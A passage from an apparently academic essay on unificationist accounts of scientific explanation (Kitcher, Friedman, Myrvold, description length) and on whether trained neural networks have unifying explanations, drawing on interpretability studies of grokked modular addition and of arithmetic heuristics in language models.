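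Myrvold replies by separating two kinds of unification. One makes facts informative about each other, and the other gives them a common origin. He agrees with Lange that either can occur without the other, but argues that only the first adds to the support a hypothesis gets from the evidence. A coincidence hypothesis about the coin lists is that someone tossed two coins and the results happened to match. Like the single-coin hypothesis, it scores 10 bits. But it was initially 1,024 times less probable than the plain two-coin hypothesis, so the extra support only makes the two equally probable. Myrvold argues that we reject the coincidence about light because it, too, was so improbable beforehand.

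In the medical case, Myrvold says the answer depends on how common the diseases are. Suppose each disease affects one patient in 128, flu and Bloom's syndrome occur independently, and both hypotheses make the symptoms equally likely. Then one patient in 16,384 has both flu and Bloom's syndrome, so lupus is 128 times as probable as the pair. But if lupus were rare enough and the other two common enough, we should favour the pair. Myrvold thinks it would be a mistake to favour lupus merely because it is one cause instead of two.

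He also shows that a common-cause hypothesis does score well on his measure when it leaves open who has the cause. Suppose that half of all patients have a disease that causes each of two symptoms in 90% of them, that 10% of other patients get each symptom, and that the symptoms are independent within each group. Each symptom then occurs in half of all patients, but both occur together in 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41%, compared with the 25% we would expect if they were unconnected. The hypothesis that such a disease exists makes one symptom informative about the other, even though a diagnosis for a particular patient doesn't.

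Blanchard agrees with most of this but thinks that unity also affects a hypothesis's prior probability. He splits the log of that prior into the log probabilities of the hypothesis's explanations of each symptom, plus the mutual information between those explanations. With our numbers, flu and Bloom's syndrome contribute −7 bits each and have no mutual information, for a total of −14. Lupus explains both symptoms, so it contributes −7 twice, but the two explanations are the same claim, so their mutual information adds back 7, for a total of −7. Lupus comes out 7 bits higher because it explains both symptoms with a single claim.

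This gives the right result in Lange's example without assuming that nature prefers single causes. But to use the formula, we must already know which part of a hypothesis explains which symptom, and Blanchard leaves that to a theory of explanation. So we can use his formula to show why a unified explanation is more credible, but not what makes it an explanation.

### Monstrous hypotheses

In *Unification*, Votsis (2015) also looks at how the parts of a hypothesis bear on each other. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, a hypothesis that combines three claims: 8,497 is not a prime number, the far side of the moon is not flat, and Elizabeth I was crowned on a Sunday. All three are true, but evidence for one does not support the others. Votsis calls such a hypothesis monstrous, after the creature Frankenstein assembled from ill-fitting parts. In a unified hypothesis, evidence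 for one part also supports the others.

More precisely, two parts A and B are connected if some consequence of A and some consequence of B meet at least one of these conditions:

- They have a further consequence in common that is at least partly true.
- One changes the probability of the other.
- Together they entail a simple claim that neither entails alone.

Votsis counts only relevant consequences. Without that restriction, any two claims would be connected, because "A or B" follows from each. Strictly, his second condition also connects parts that count against each other, so it is looser than requiring that parts confirm one another.

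The test helps with Salmon's objection that we can split Newton's law of gravitation into separate claims about bodies of different sizes. For Votsis it doesn't matter how many pieces we split the law into, as long as evidence about planets also makes the claim about lead balls more probable.

Votsis insists that these connections are facts about the universe, independent of anyone's opinions. This avoids the reliance on a community's evidence that caused trouble for Friedman, but it makes the test hard to apply. We would need to know the objective probability of one part of a theory given another, and Votsis himself treats the difficulty of applying the test as a serious problem.

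### Counting the bits

Co-explanation doesn't penalize a hypothesis for being complicated. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that conspiracy theories often do well on it because they connect many events through hidden meetings and motives. These theories become more complicated as they grow to explain contrary evidence and the supposed cover-up, which counts against them by other measures.

Minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, compares hypotheses by how briefly they let us describe the data. To describe data D with a hypothesis H, we state H and then state whatever H leaves open or gets wrong. The best hypothesis has the smallest total length, L(H) + L(D | H).

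One example is the table for addition modulo 113, a task on which researchers have also trained small neural networks. We add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each could be any of 113 numbers, which takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits to specify, so listing them all takes about 87,000 bits. A program that generates the table might have 50 characters, or 400 bits at 8 bits a character, which is less than half a percent of the length of the list.

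The rule still shortens the description even if some entries break it. In a simple code, each correction takes about 13.6 bits for the entry's position and 6.8 for its correct value. With 100 exceptions, the total rises to about 2,450 bits, under 3% of the list's length. But if the entries were random, the rule would fit only about one in 113 of them, and correcting the rest would take about three times as many bits as the list.

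Description length lets us weigh a premise against the facts it yields, a comparison that Schurz and Lambert left open. Stating a premise takes some bits, but it saves the bits we would otherwise need to state those facts. "α, therefore α" saves nothing, because we still have to state every α. Joining Kepler's laws to Boyle's with "and" saves nothing either. Adding "God willed that" to every premise makes the description longer without removing anything from it.

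We can also settle cases that Kitcher's three standards left undecided. Suppose that ten alleles out of 1,000 show meiotic drive, and that stating a probability takes 7 bits. A single pattern with a blank for the probability needs 7,000 bits to fill it in for every allele. If we instead keep Mendel's ½ in one pattern and list the exceptions under a second, we need about 10 bits to identify each exception and 7 to give its probability, or 170 bits, plus the bits needed to state the second pattern. As long as exceptions are rare, using two patterns is better because it takes fewer bits.

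Description length is closely related to probability, because an efficient code describes an outcome with probability P in about −log₂ P bits. Describing the two instruments' readings takes 3 bits if they share one unknown value, which we state once for both, and 6 bits if their values are independent. "Exactly 5" determines both readings, but choosing 5 from the eight possible values takes 3 bits. The perfect prediction therefore ties with the vaguer shared unknown value, where before it scored worse. The result is the same if we record the difference between the readings.

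Accidental generalisations can still shorten a description without explaining the facts described. If the Rotary Club in Gijsbers's ruined town is large enough, "every member is bald" shortens the description of the town, even though being a member doesn't explain why anyone is bald.

The choice of language matters here too, because someone could design a language in which a single letter stands for an entire random table. Computer scientists have partly solved this problem by showing that any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so changing languages alters the length of the shortest description by at most a constant. A translator of a few thousand bits hardly matters if the data would take millions of bits to list, but it could change which description of two instrument readings is shortest. For small sets of facts, we still need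 some reason to prefer ordinary vocabulary to "is either hexed, or unhexed and made of sodium chloride", and Kitcher meant projectible predicates to provide one. No general procedure can find the shortest description either, so we can never be sure that someone won't find a shorter one.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, applies this idea to people. He claims that understanding something means having compressed information about it in a mentally useful form. Someone who understands can generate the information they need from a small "kernel" of representation. On this view, a person who knows the rule for addition modulo 113 understands the addition table, unlike someone who has memorised all 12,769 entries, even if both answer every question correctly.

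Wilkenfeld's account requires the ability to use the kernel. This answers the obvious objection that a compressed file on a disk understands nothing, and neither does a student who has memorised a formula they can't use. The requirement also helps with Shaffer's example of a few principles so inscrutable that nobody could work with them.

A more serious worry is that a short rule can be useful without explaining why anything happens. Kepler's relation between period and distance lets an astronomer work out a planet's period from its distance from the sun. Newton's theory explains the relation, but adding it to a description of only those periods and distances would make the description longer. Wilkenfeld could answer that Newton's theory also covers moons and tides, so it compresses more overall. But the theory would still seem to improve our understanding of the planets if there were no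 moons or tides.

The barometer raises a similar problem, because a rule that predicts storms from falling barometers compresses weather records and is easy to use. Wilkenfeld might say that the information we need includes what would happen if someone pushed the needle down, which the rule gets wrong. This is a good answer, but it means the kernel must include causal information.

Description length also doesn't capture how the parts of someone's knowledge depend on one another. *Compressing Graphs* tries to include this by modeling the content of understanding as a compressible graph, which combines compression with the idea that understanding has a holistic structure.

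### Direction, and evidence without explanation

None of these measures accounts for why the pole's height explains the shadow's length but not the reverse. Myrvold's I is symmetric, so when we know the angle of the sun, the height gives exactly as much information about the length as the length gives about the height. Description length has the same problem when the rule is reversible, as it is here. We can describe a thousand poles and their shadows by listing the heights and deriving the shadows, or by listing the shadows and deriving the heights, and both descriptions are about equally long. Schurz (2015) argues in *Causality and Unification* that causality itself unifies statistical regularities, but even if he is right, the direction of an explanation would still come from the causes.

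Probability also measures evidence, which isn't the same as explanation. Roche and Sober (2019) argue that the two are entirely separate. On their view, once we have made an observation, learning that a hypothesis would explain it doesn't make the hypothesis any more probable. Lange (2020) replies that nobody needs to hold the position they attack, because defenders of inference to the best explanation can say that explanatory virtues affect our confidence through our background opinions, not independently of them. But even if Lange is right, this only shows that explanatory power can be evidence for a hypothesis. We would still need an account of what explanatory power is.

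Myrvold doesn't claim that his measure of unification, U, also measures explanation. He grants that a common origin can deepen our understanding and make a theory more worth pursuing, whatever it adds to the evidence. The coin lists show why U can't measure explanation. Before we see the lists, the hypothesis that both report the same tosses of one coin makes each list highly informative about the other. Once we have read both and added them to our background knowledge, neither gives us new information about the other. U then falls to zero, but the hypothesis still explains why the lists match.

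## The dispute over whether neural networks have unifying explanations

Machine-learning researchers often assume that networks become less explainable as they become more accurate, because the most accurate networks tend to be the most complex. Erasmus and colleagues reject this assumption. They hold that adding complexity to an explanation never makes a phenomenon less explainable, which they call the indefeasibility thesis. The thesis led to an exchange about whether a unificationist can accept it.

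### Four accounts without a size limit

Erasmus and colleagues test the thesis on four accounts of explanation. On Hempel's deductive-nomological model, we can replace one law with a dozen that jointly entail it, and the fact to be explained still follows. On his inductive-statistical model, where laws only make an outcome probable, new statistics can change the probability but not the form of the argument. On Salmon's causal account, adding processes and interactions makes an explanation longer but no less causal. The fourth account comes from the new mechanists, philosophers who explain a phenomenon by the parts and activities that regularly produce it, as biologists explain protein synthesis by ribosomes and the molecules that bind to them. Adding parts to such an explanation doesn't make it any less mechanistic.

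Their test case is the network that sorts mammograms by breast density, as fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense. Dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. The developers used ResNet-18, a standard design for classifying images. Its first 17 layers are convolutions, which apply small grids of weights to every patch of the image in turn, and its last layer turns the results into a score for each category. The developers drew on 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. On the test images, the network agreed with experts 87% of the time on whether tissue was dense and 77% of the time on which of the four categories it belonged to. In clinical use at Massachusetts General Hospital, those figures were 94% and 90%.

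Erasmus and colleagues sketch a deductive, a statistical, a causal and a mechanistic explanation of a neural network that labels images. The deductive one lists the weights and derives the label. The statistical one explains why the network is usually right, by citing how the developers trained it and on which images. The causal one follows signals from the pixels to the scores. The mechanistic one treats nodes and layers as parts. It could also describe the computer's circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues see no need for this unless the labels depend on hardware details.

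The thesis holds for these four accounts because none of them limits the number of premises, processes or parts, but it might fail for an account that sets such a limit.

### Prasetya's objection and the reply

Prasetya agrees about the four accounts but points out that unificationism is missing from the list. On Kitcher's account, an explanation is better if it yields more kinds of conclusions and worse if it needs more kinds of premises, so complexity can count both for and against it.

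Prasetya then applies Kitcher's three standards to the classifier. It does well on stringency, because only the pixel values of the image can fill the blanks in the first layer. It does badly on range, because it only classifies images of breast tissue, and on economy, because he counts the information about each of the millions of weights as a premise. One could join these premises into a single one with "and", but he dismisses this as gerrymandering. He concludes that the classifier has no unifying explanation, and that the same is true of AI systems in general, unless a smaller set of principles entails the weights.

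Prasetya says a unificationist judges an explanation by how efficiently it organises our beliefs, so it makes no difference how hard the explanation is to follow. The Schrödinger equation is harder to follow than Newton's law of gravitation because it requires more advanced mathematics, but for a unificationist that doesn't make it a worse explanation. Erasmus and colleagues had said that complexity reduces only understanding, which depends partly on the person. Prasetya thinks there is also an objective kind of understanding, which a list of millions of weights fails to provide.

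Räz distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something else, and the complaint about range seems to mix the two. If we want to understand breast tissue, the classifier does have a narrow range. But Erasmus and colleagues wanted to explain why the network labels an image "dense", and the weights yield every label it will ever give. The number of premises is therefore the more serious problem.

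Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, grant that a long description of one network may add many premises and yield few new conclusions, but they make two replies. The first is that a derivation from a poorly unified set of arguments is still an explanation, though it may advance our understanding less. The second is that unificationism is a way of assessing theories, so we should ask how well theories of AI unify, not whether each derivation does. AI may have no theory that unifies as Newton's or Darwin's did, but researchers reuse many methods across many systems, which Erasmus and Brunet count as some degree of unification. Freeborn, another philosopher, later answered both sides by considering what structure a trained network contains.

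### Whether second best still explains

Prasetya says that explanation comes in degrees on Kitcher's account. Any cutoff would be arbitrary, but he thinks some cases, including the classifier, still clearly fail to explain. Erasmus and Brunet agree that explanation comes in degrees but deny that there is a cutoff. Neither position quite matches Kitcher's text.

For Kitcher, an argument explains only if it belongs to the explanatory store, the set of arguments that best unifies a community's beliefs. Erasmus and Brunet write as if it could belong to any set that unifies those beliefs. Kitcher's use of "acceptable" may have misled them. He calls any set of arguments acceptable if its steps are valid and its premises are accepted, but this only qualifies the set for comparison with others.

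The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* calls Kitcher's position the "winner-take-all" conception. Woodward's point about superseded theories applies here too. Without the winner-take-all conception, Erasmus and Brunet need some other test to rule out the argument from hexed salt.

Kitcher gives some support for a looser reading. He admitted that we still use Newtonian mechanics to explain the paths of objects, although we no longer think it strictly true, and he called his requirement that premises be accepted an idealisation. But this concession is about premises that are approximately true, and it doesn't imply that every valid derivation explains something.

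Kitcher's text doesn't support Prasetya's verdict either. Kitcher compares sets of arguments and requires no minimum degree of unification. He rejects the argument from the spell because chemists can derive the same conclusion from a pattern that covers all salt. But nobody has a better derivation of the label "dense" for a particular mammogram than the one from the network's weights. If we leave that derivation out, we lose conclusions, and if we include it, we may have to add a pattern. If we do have to add one, one set has more conclusions and the other has fewer patterns, so Kitcher's formal test can't rank them.

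The derivation may explain something even though it is long. Whether it belongs in the explanatory store depends on how many patterns it adds, which depends on how we treat the weights.

### Eleven million premises or eleven million blanks

Prasetya treats the weights as fixed parts of the pattern, so the only blanks are for the pixels and the pattern applies to a single network. Even then, he counts differently from Kitcher, who doesn't directly penalise a pattern for having many premises. For example, Kitcher's modern pattern for genetics includes the DNA sequence of every relevant allele and details of cell biology. By Kitcher's count, the classifier needs one enormous pattern.

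Kitcher's definitions also allow another reading, which neither side of the exchange considers. We can treat the weights as values that fill blanks. The pattern for a single node would then be:

1. The node receives the numbers x₁, …, xₙ.
2. Its weights are w₁, …, wₙ and its constant is b.
3. Its output is therefore f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Suppose a node receives 2 and 5, its weights are 3 and −1, its constant is 1, and f replaces negative values with zero. Its output is 3 × 2 − 1 × 5 + 1 = 2. The same three lines cover every other such node, and the outputs of one layer fill the blanks for the next. We need a few more patterns for steps such as choosing the category with the highest score.

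On this reading, a few patterns are enough to derive the classifier's labels, and the same patterns cover networks that recognise cats or assess loan applications. The patterns consist almost entirely of arithmetic, which the explanatory store already contains. Adding the derivations of the labels to the store therefore yields many new conclusions and hardly any new patterns, so by Kitcher's standard the classifier has a unifying explanation.

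Friedman's idea leads to the opposite conclusion, because he counts brute facts. Turning the weights into fillings doesn't reduce the number of brute facts, and anyone with the file can still check each weight separately. Even if the developers had run the network on all 58,894 mammograms, they would be using about eleven million weights to explain 58,894 labels, or nearly 190 brute facts per label.

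Friedman counts only facts that we have separate grounds for accepting. This excludes the labels of images that nobody has run the network on, because our only ground for accepting those labels is the calculation from the weights. Almost all the labels that the weights determine are of this kind, because even if the images were only 100 pixels square and every pixel were black or white, there would be 2^10,000 possible images.

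This also shows a weakness in Friedman's verdict. If hospitals ran the network on twelve million more images and recorded the labels, there would be more labels than weights, and on Friedman's account the weights would start to explain the labels, even though the derivations hadn't changed. Roche and Sober make the same objection about the gas laws.

Kitcher's verdict has a different weakness, which concerns stringency. Räz describes an early theorem that neural networks of a certain kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as we like. So if we could choose the weights freely, we could use the node pattern to derive almost any set of labels. Kitcher requires accepted premises, so we can use only the network's actual weights. But we can still infer very little from the pattern itself about which labels to expect.

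Newton's second law has the same limitation on its own. It relates force to mass and acceleration, so a physicist who could posit any force could derive any path. Newtonian mechanics is stringent because the law of gravitation also restricts what the forces can be. The node pattern doesn't similarly restrict the weights. Prasetya is therefore right to ask about principles from which the weights might be derived, even though he counts premises differently from Kitcher.

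### Reusing a method

Erasmus and Brunet give several examples of unification in AI research. Developers train many different networks by gradient descent. They use the ResNet-18 design for many tasks, including sorting images into more than 1,000 categories. Researchers can also approximate many different networks with decision trees, surrogate models that reach a label through a series of yes-or-no questions.

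But a method can apply to many things without giving them a common explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes unifying phenomena by shared causes from describing them in a shared mathematical framework. Physicists can use Lagrange's equations to describe both a system of gravitating masses and an electric circuit, but this doesn't show that gravity and electricity have anything physical in common. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, psychologists summarise the results of several intelligence tests by how strongly each test is related to a single common factor. With ten tests, they can derive all 45 correlations between pairs from ten numbers. If two tests have values of 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation between them should be their product, 0.56. But this doesn't by itself show what causes people to do well on the tests.

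Decision trees are the weakest of the examples. A tree fitted to a loan model might test income and then past debts, while one fitted to the mammogram classifier might test brightness in part of the image. Researchers build both trees by the same procedure, but the trees share only the form "if the answer is yes, go left". That form is too loose, like the Aristotelian syllogism that Kitcher rejected, so we learn nothing from it about what the two networks have in common.

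The trees also fail Kitcher's more basic requirement that a derivation have true premises. To derive the network's label from a tree, we need the premise that the network always gives the same label as the tree. If the two disagree on five images in a hundred, that premise is false. We could restrict it to the images on which they agree, but then we would need a way to identify those images.

The shared design is a better example if we treat the weights as fillings, because the same patterns of calculation then occur in every network that uses it. Gradient descent is better still, because it produced the networks' weights and is not just a way to describe them afterward. It gives related networks a common origin, as descent from one ancestral species does for bats and moles in Kitcher's reconstruction of Darwin. But to derive the label "dense" for one mammogram from gradient descent, we would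 also need the starting weights and all 41,479 training images. Gradient descent can more easily explain why trained networks generally fit their training data than why a network produces a particular label, and the difference is large.

Assessing theories instead of single derivations doesn't settle the dispute in Erasmus and Brunet's favor either. Kitcher assessed whole sets of arguments, but he used the result to decide which individual arguments explain. A unified theory of training would help explain a single label only if we could derive that label from it.

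Erasmus and Brunet also quote a passage in which Kitcher concedes that logical derivation may be a "ham-fisted" way to develop his idea and says that the philosopher Paul Churchland had urged him to consider neural networks instead. But Kitcher was discussing how to represent the reuse of one way of thinking, so the passage gives no reason to think that the networks themselves have unifying explanations.

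### Whether accounts of scientific explanation apply to networks

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, rejects the assumption, shared by both sides, that philosophers can apply accounts of scientific explanation to networks. He says that Erasmus and colleagues' claim is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, since something always produces it. He thinks the claim is false if an explanation has to be a true description that people can give.

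Páez's best argument relies on Hempel's claim that a statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts can't be a law. Páez says that a description of a trained network is such a list, so it can't be a law. This is a strong objection to the deductive-nomological explanation of the mammogram label, but a weak one to Kitcher's account, which didn't require laws.

Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network uses, because many settings of the weights perform equally well. This confuses inferring the weights from the outputs with reading them directly. Suppose a network's output is 2f(x) + 3f(−x), where each term comes from one hidden node. Swapping the two nodes along with their weights changes no outputs, so we can't tell from the outputs which node is which. But the developers can open the file and read the weights. The objection works only for outsiders who can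 do no more than send inputs to a company's model and see the outputs.

He is equally critical of the causal accounts. He regards talk of signals as only an analogy, because the numbers that pass between nodes aren't physical quantities. The computer's circuits do contain real causes, but different runs of the same program may use different physical components. He sets aside the exchange about Kitcher because he thinks Erasmus and Brunet's position depends on their defence of the deductive-nomological model. Their first reply does depend on it, since they argue that Kitcher's derivations are deductive-nomological explanations, but Kitcher's account itself doesn't, and it can apply to a network even if the network's weights aren't laws.

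In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman agrees that networks aren't causal systems in the strict sense, but he thinks they can still be explained. He regards a network as an abstract mathematical object that computers can implement well or badly. If a memory fault makes a computer print "fatty" when the calculation gives "dense", the computer has malfunctioned, but the function the network defines is unchanged. He concludes that explanations of networks resemble explanations in mathematics.

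His preferred account concerns how the output would change if the input, the weights or the training data were different. But he also proposes unificationism as a candidate, in which an explanation would group many input-output pairs under one pattern of argument. This fits Kitcher's account, which he had always meant to cover mathematics. It also makes the objection about causes less pressing, since nobody expects a mathematical proof to cite causes.

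The asymmetry problem remains, however. Equations allow inferences in both directions, and Buijsman notes that researchers can sometimes work out from a network's behaviour which data its developers trained it on. But we don't think that the behaviour explains the data. He answers that a program has a built-in order in which the computer must carry out its steps, so changing the input can affect the output, but not the reverse.

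A unificationist can't simply adopt this answer, because the order comes from how computers run programs, which is causal. Kitcher's account offers a different answer for the mammogram classifier. Thousands of images receive the label "dense", so we can derive the label from the image but not the image from the label. The backward pattern therefore yields far fewer conclusions. But this doesn't work for a network that multiplies its input by 3. We can derive the input 2 from the output 6 as easily as the output from the input, so Barnes's objection still applies.

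Some mathematical explanations cover many classifiers without mentioning their weights. One of Buijsman's examples is that, except in special cases, no classifier can meet three definitions of fairness between two groups at once. The first requires the classifier to give positive results at the same rate in both groups. The second requires it to be equally accurate in both groups for people who have the condition it tests for, and the third requires the same for people who don't.

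The reason is arithmetic. Suppose a share b of a group carries a disease, and a test flags a share t of carriers and a share u of everyone else. The test then flags b × t + (1 − b) × u of the whole group. If t is 90% and u is 10%, it flags 50% of a group in which half the people are carriers, but only 18% of a group in which a tenth are. When t and u are the same for two groups with different shares of carriers, the test can flag equal shares of both groups only if t equals u, which means that it is no more likely to flag a carrier than anyone else.

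This explains the conflict between the definitions for every classifier at once, whether it is a network with eleven million weights or a blood test. It does so by leaving out everything that distinguishes one classifier from another, so it can't explain why the mammogram network labels a particular image "dense".

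## Whether trained networks contain unified structure

A trained network can produce the same outputs with a single procedure or with many separate ones, each for a small group of inputs. We can explain its outputs from a few principles if it uses a single procedure, but we may need a long list if it uses many. Prasetya and his critics discussed trained networks as if they were all alike inside.

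Freeborn argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026) that training normally produces piecemeal networks and that unified ones appear only under special conditions. He agrees with Prasetya about typical networks, and with Erasmus and Brunet that some networks contain simple, general structure. In a companion paper, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), he describes the understanding that deep learning achieves as only weakly unifying.

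### Why piecemeal solutions come easily

The first of Freeborn's three grounds is that a network can easily fit data in pieces. Many networks use nodes that replace negative values with zero, and these networks build every curve out of straight segments. Suppose developers train one to square numbers, using 0, 1 and 2 as examples. Two nodes are enough to fit them. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs x − 1 when that is positive, and the network adds the first output to twice the second. It correctly gives 0, 1 and 4. At 1.5 it gives 2.5, close to the true value of 2.25. But at 10 it gives 28 instead of 100, and at −2 it gives 0 instead of 4, because nothing in it reflects that a number and its negative have the same square.

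With more nodes, a network can fit more points this way, whether or not they follow any rule. Freeborn cites Zhang and colleagues (2017), who found that networks could learn completely random labels without error, although networks of the same design generalised well when the labels were real.

He also argues that training tends to reach piecemeal solutions first. A small step of gradient descent can improve the fit for a few examples without capturing the one rule that many examples follow. For instance, networks that classify photographs often learn to rely on an object's texture or background when its shape would be a better guide.

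Once a piecemeal solution fits every training example, gradient descent has almost no loss left to reduce, so the weights stay roughly where they are.

Freeborn concludes that unity usually requires something in the training that keeps favouring simpler solutions after the errors have gone, and data that follows a simple rule the network's design can represent. He tentatively adds that the form of the inputs may matter too. Developers can also build a symmetry of the subject matter into a network's design, which leaves fewer piecemeal solutions for training to find. Freeborn doesn't expect greater size alone to make networks unified.

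The point about straight segments shows less than it seems to, because the network that Freeborn treats as his best example of unity contains the same kind of node. He accepts that many local computations can together follow a real structure if they are organised in the right way. We have to look inside the network to find out whether they are.

### Addition on a circle

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks can begin to generalise long after they have memorised their training examples, an effect they called grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how one such network works. Mechanistic interpretability research explains a trained network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and computations that cause it.

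Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes just before 6. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100%.

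The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations, like the turns of an hour hand on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Adding them gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees. The hand ends up at 2, which is the right answer for 9 + 5 on a clock. There is no need to subtract 12, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

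The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine and combines them with a standard formula, cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b. For our two angles this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. On our clock, 2 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbour 3 scores cos 30° = 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

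The gap between 1 and 0.87 is small, and on a clock with 113 hours the neighbour would score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several speeds and adds up the scores. Suppose a second clock turns 150 degrees for each hour. Then 9 + 5 comes to 2,100 degrees, which leaves 300 after five full turns. The number 2 is also at 300 degrees, so it scores 1 again. But 3 is at 90 degrees, which is 210 degrees away, so it scores −0.87. Across the two clocks, the right answer scores 2, its neighbour scores 0, and no wrong answer scores more than 1.

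The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five speeds, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the slowest possible one. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and each of its neighbours scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. The outputs of 433 of the 512 nodes in the hidden layer closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing those outputs with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

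This partly answers Prasetya's question of whether a smaller set of principles entails a network's weights. The table that converts the hidden nodes' outputs into scores has 113 × 512 = 57,856 entries. Nanda and colleagues reconstructed it with an error of under 0.55% from the sines and cosines of five frequencies and ten numbers for each node, or 5,120 numbers in all. The rotation method accounts for nearly all of the table's structure, though it doesn't entail every entry. In Kitcher's terms, the network uses one pattern, with blanks for the two numbers being added and the frequency, and fills it in five times for each sum, once for each frequency.

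### The pressure that removed the memorised answers

Nanda and colleagues trained the network with weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step. A weight that did nothing to reduce the loss would therefore fall to about 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps. Weight decay continues after the network has learned all its training examples, so it provides the lasting pressure that Freeborn's account requires.

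To see when the rotation method appeared, Nanda and colleagues tested the network at different stages of training, removing either the five frequencies or everything else. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the rotation method gradually formed, but the network still did badly on sums outside the training set. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped.

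So for thousands of passes the network contained both a general method and a set of memorised answers, and nobody could have known this from its accuracy. The change Freeborn describes, from a patchwork to a single structure, was gradual and mostly complete before the sudden improvement.

The best evidence for Freeborn's claim about stability is that the same type of network, on the same task, never generalised when Nanda and colleagues left out weight decay and every similar pressure. However, they also cite Thilak and colleagues (2022), who argue that grokking can occur without any explicit pressure of this kind, because of an irregularity in training that may have the same effect.

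They also found that when the network had enough training data, the delay disappeared, and its performance on training sums and new sums improved together. This counts against the idea that piecemeal solutions always come first. The result makes sense in terms of description length, because a list of memorised answers grows with every example while a rule stays the same length. The amount of data therefore seems to be another condition for unity that Freeborn doesn't list.

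Later studies support the main finding but show how specific it is. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the same kind of circular structure in simpler two-layer networks and shows that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses. We can therefore explain why a network adds by rotation, but its use of frequencies 14 and 35 rather than others is an accident of those weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same task. According to *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), grokking becomes weaker as the number of inputs added rises from two to five. Other operations may also be harder to explain than addition because, as *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits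 and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out, not all of them have an exact method for researchers to look for.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

A large language model learns arithmetic under very different conditions. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and sums make up only a small part of that collection.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four such models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one internal part's activity with its activity on an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer changed. In the smaller Llama 3 model, which has eight billion weights, the parts they identified as important accounted for 96% of the whole model's performance, measured by the score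 given to the right answer. In each of 16 layers, 200 nodes did most of the computation.

Many of these nodes responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when it fell within a certain range. For 226 − 68, many nodes each raised the score of 158 slightly, which gave it the highest total, though no single node identified it as the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

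They sorted the nodes into types by the patterns that activated them, and classified 91% of the 3,200 most important nodes for each operation. When they switched off all the nodes of one type, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems to which that type applied, and by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further because other types still contributed to each answer.

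Nikankin and colleagues also looked for an earlier method that the rules of thumb might have replaced. They examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant nodes per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The rules accumulated gradually, and no general method replaced them during this period, whereas rotation had replaced memorised answers in the small network.

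Freeborn thinks his account predicts this, since nothing in a language model's training favours simplicity in arithmetic specifically. He may be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because the small network and the language models differ in size, data, task and training.

The study also fits badly with his suggestion that language models break numbers into pieces, which hides their structure. The smaller Llama 3 model represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, just as the small network did with its 113 numbers. Nikankin and colleagues suspect something closer to the opposite. People add long numbers digit by digit, so models that receive each digit separately might learn a different method.

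Researchers have found similar results outside arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on planetary orbits and found that it didn't recover Newton's law. A model can predict an orbit from regularities like Kepler's, so accurate predictions don't show that it has learned anything more general. Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training can leave a network's internal representations fractured even when its outputs are correct.

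### Many mechanisms in one model

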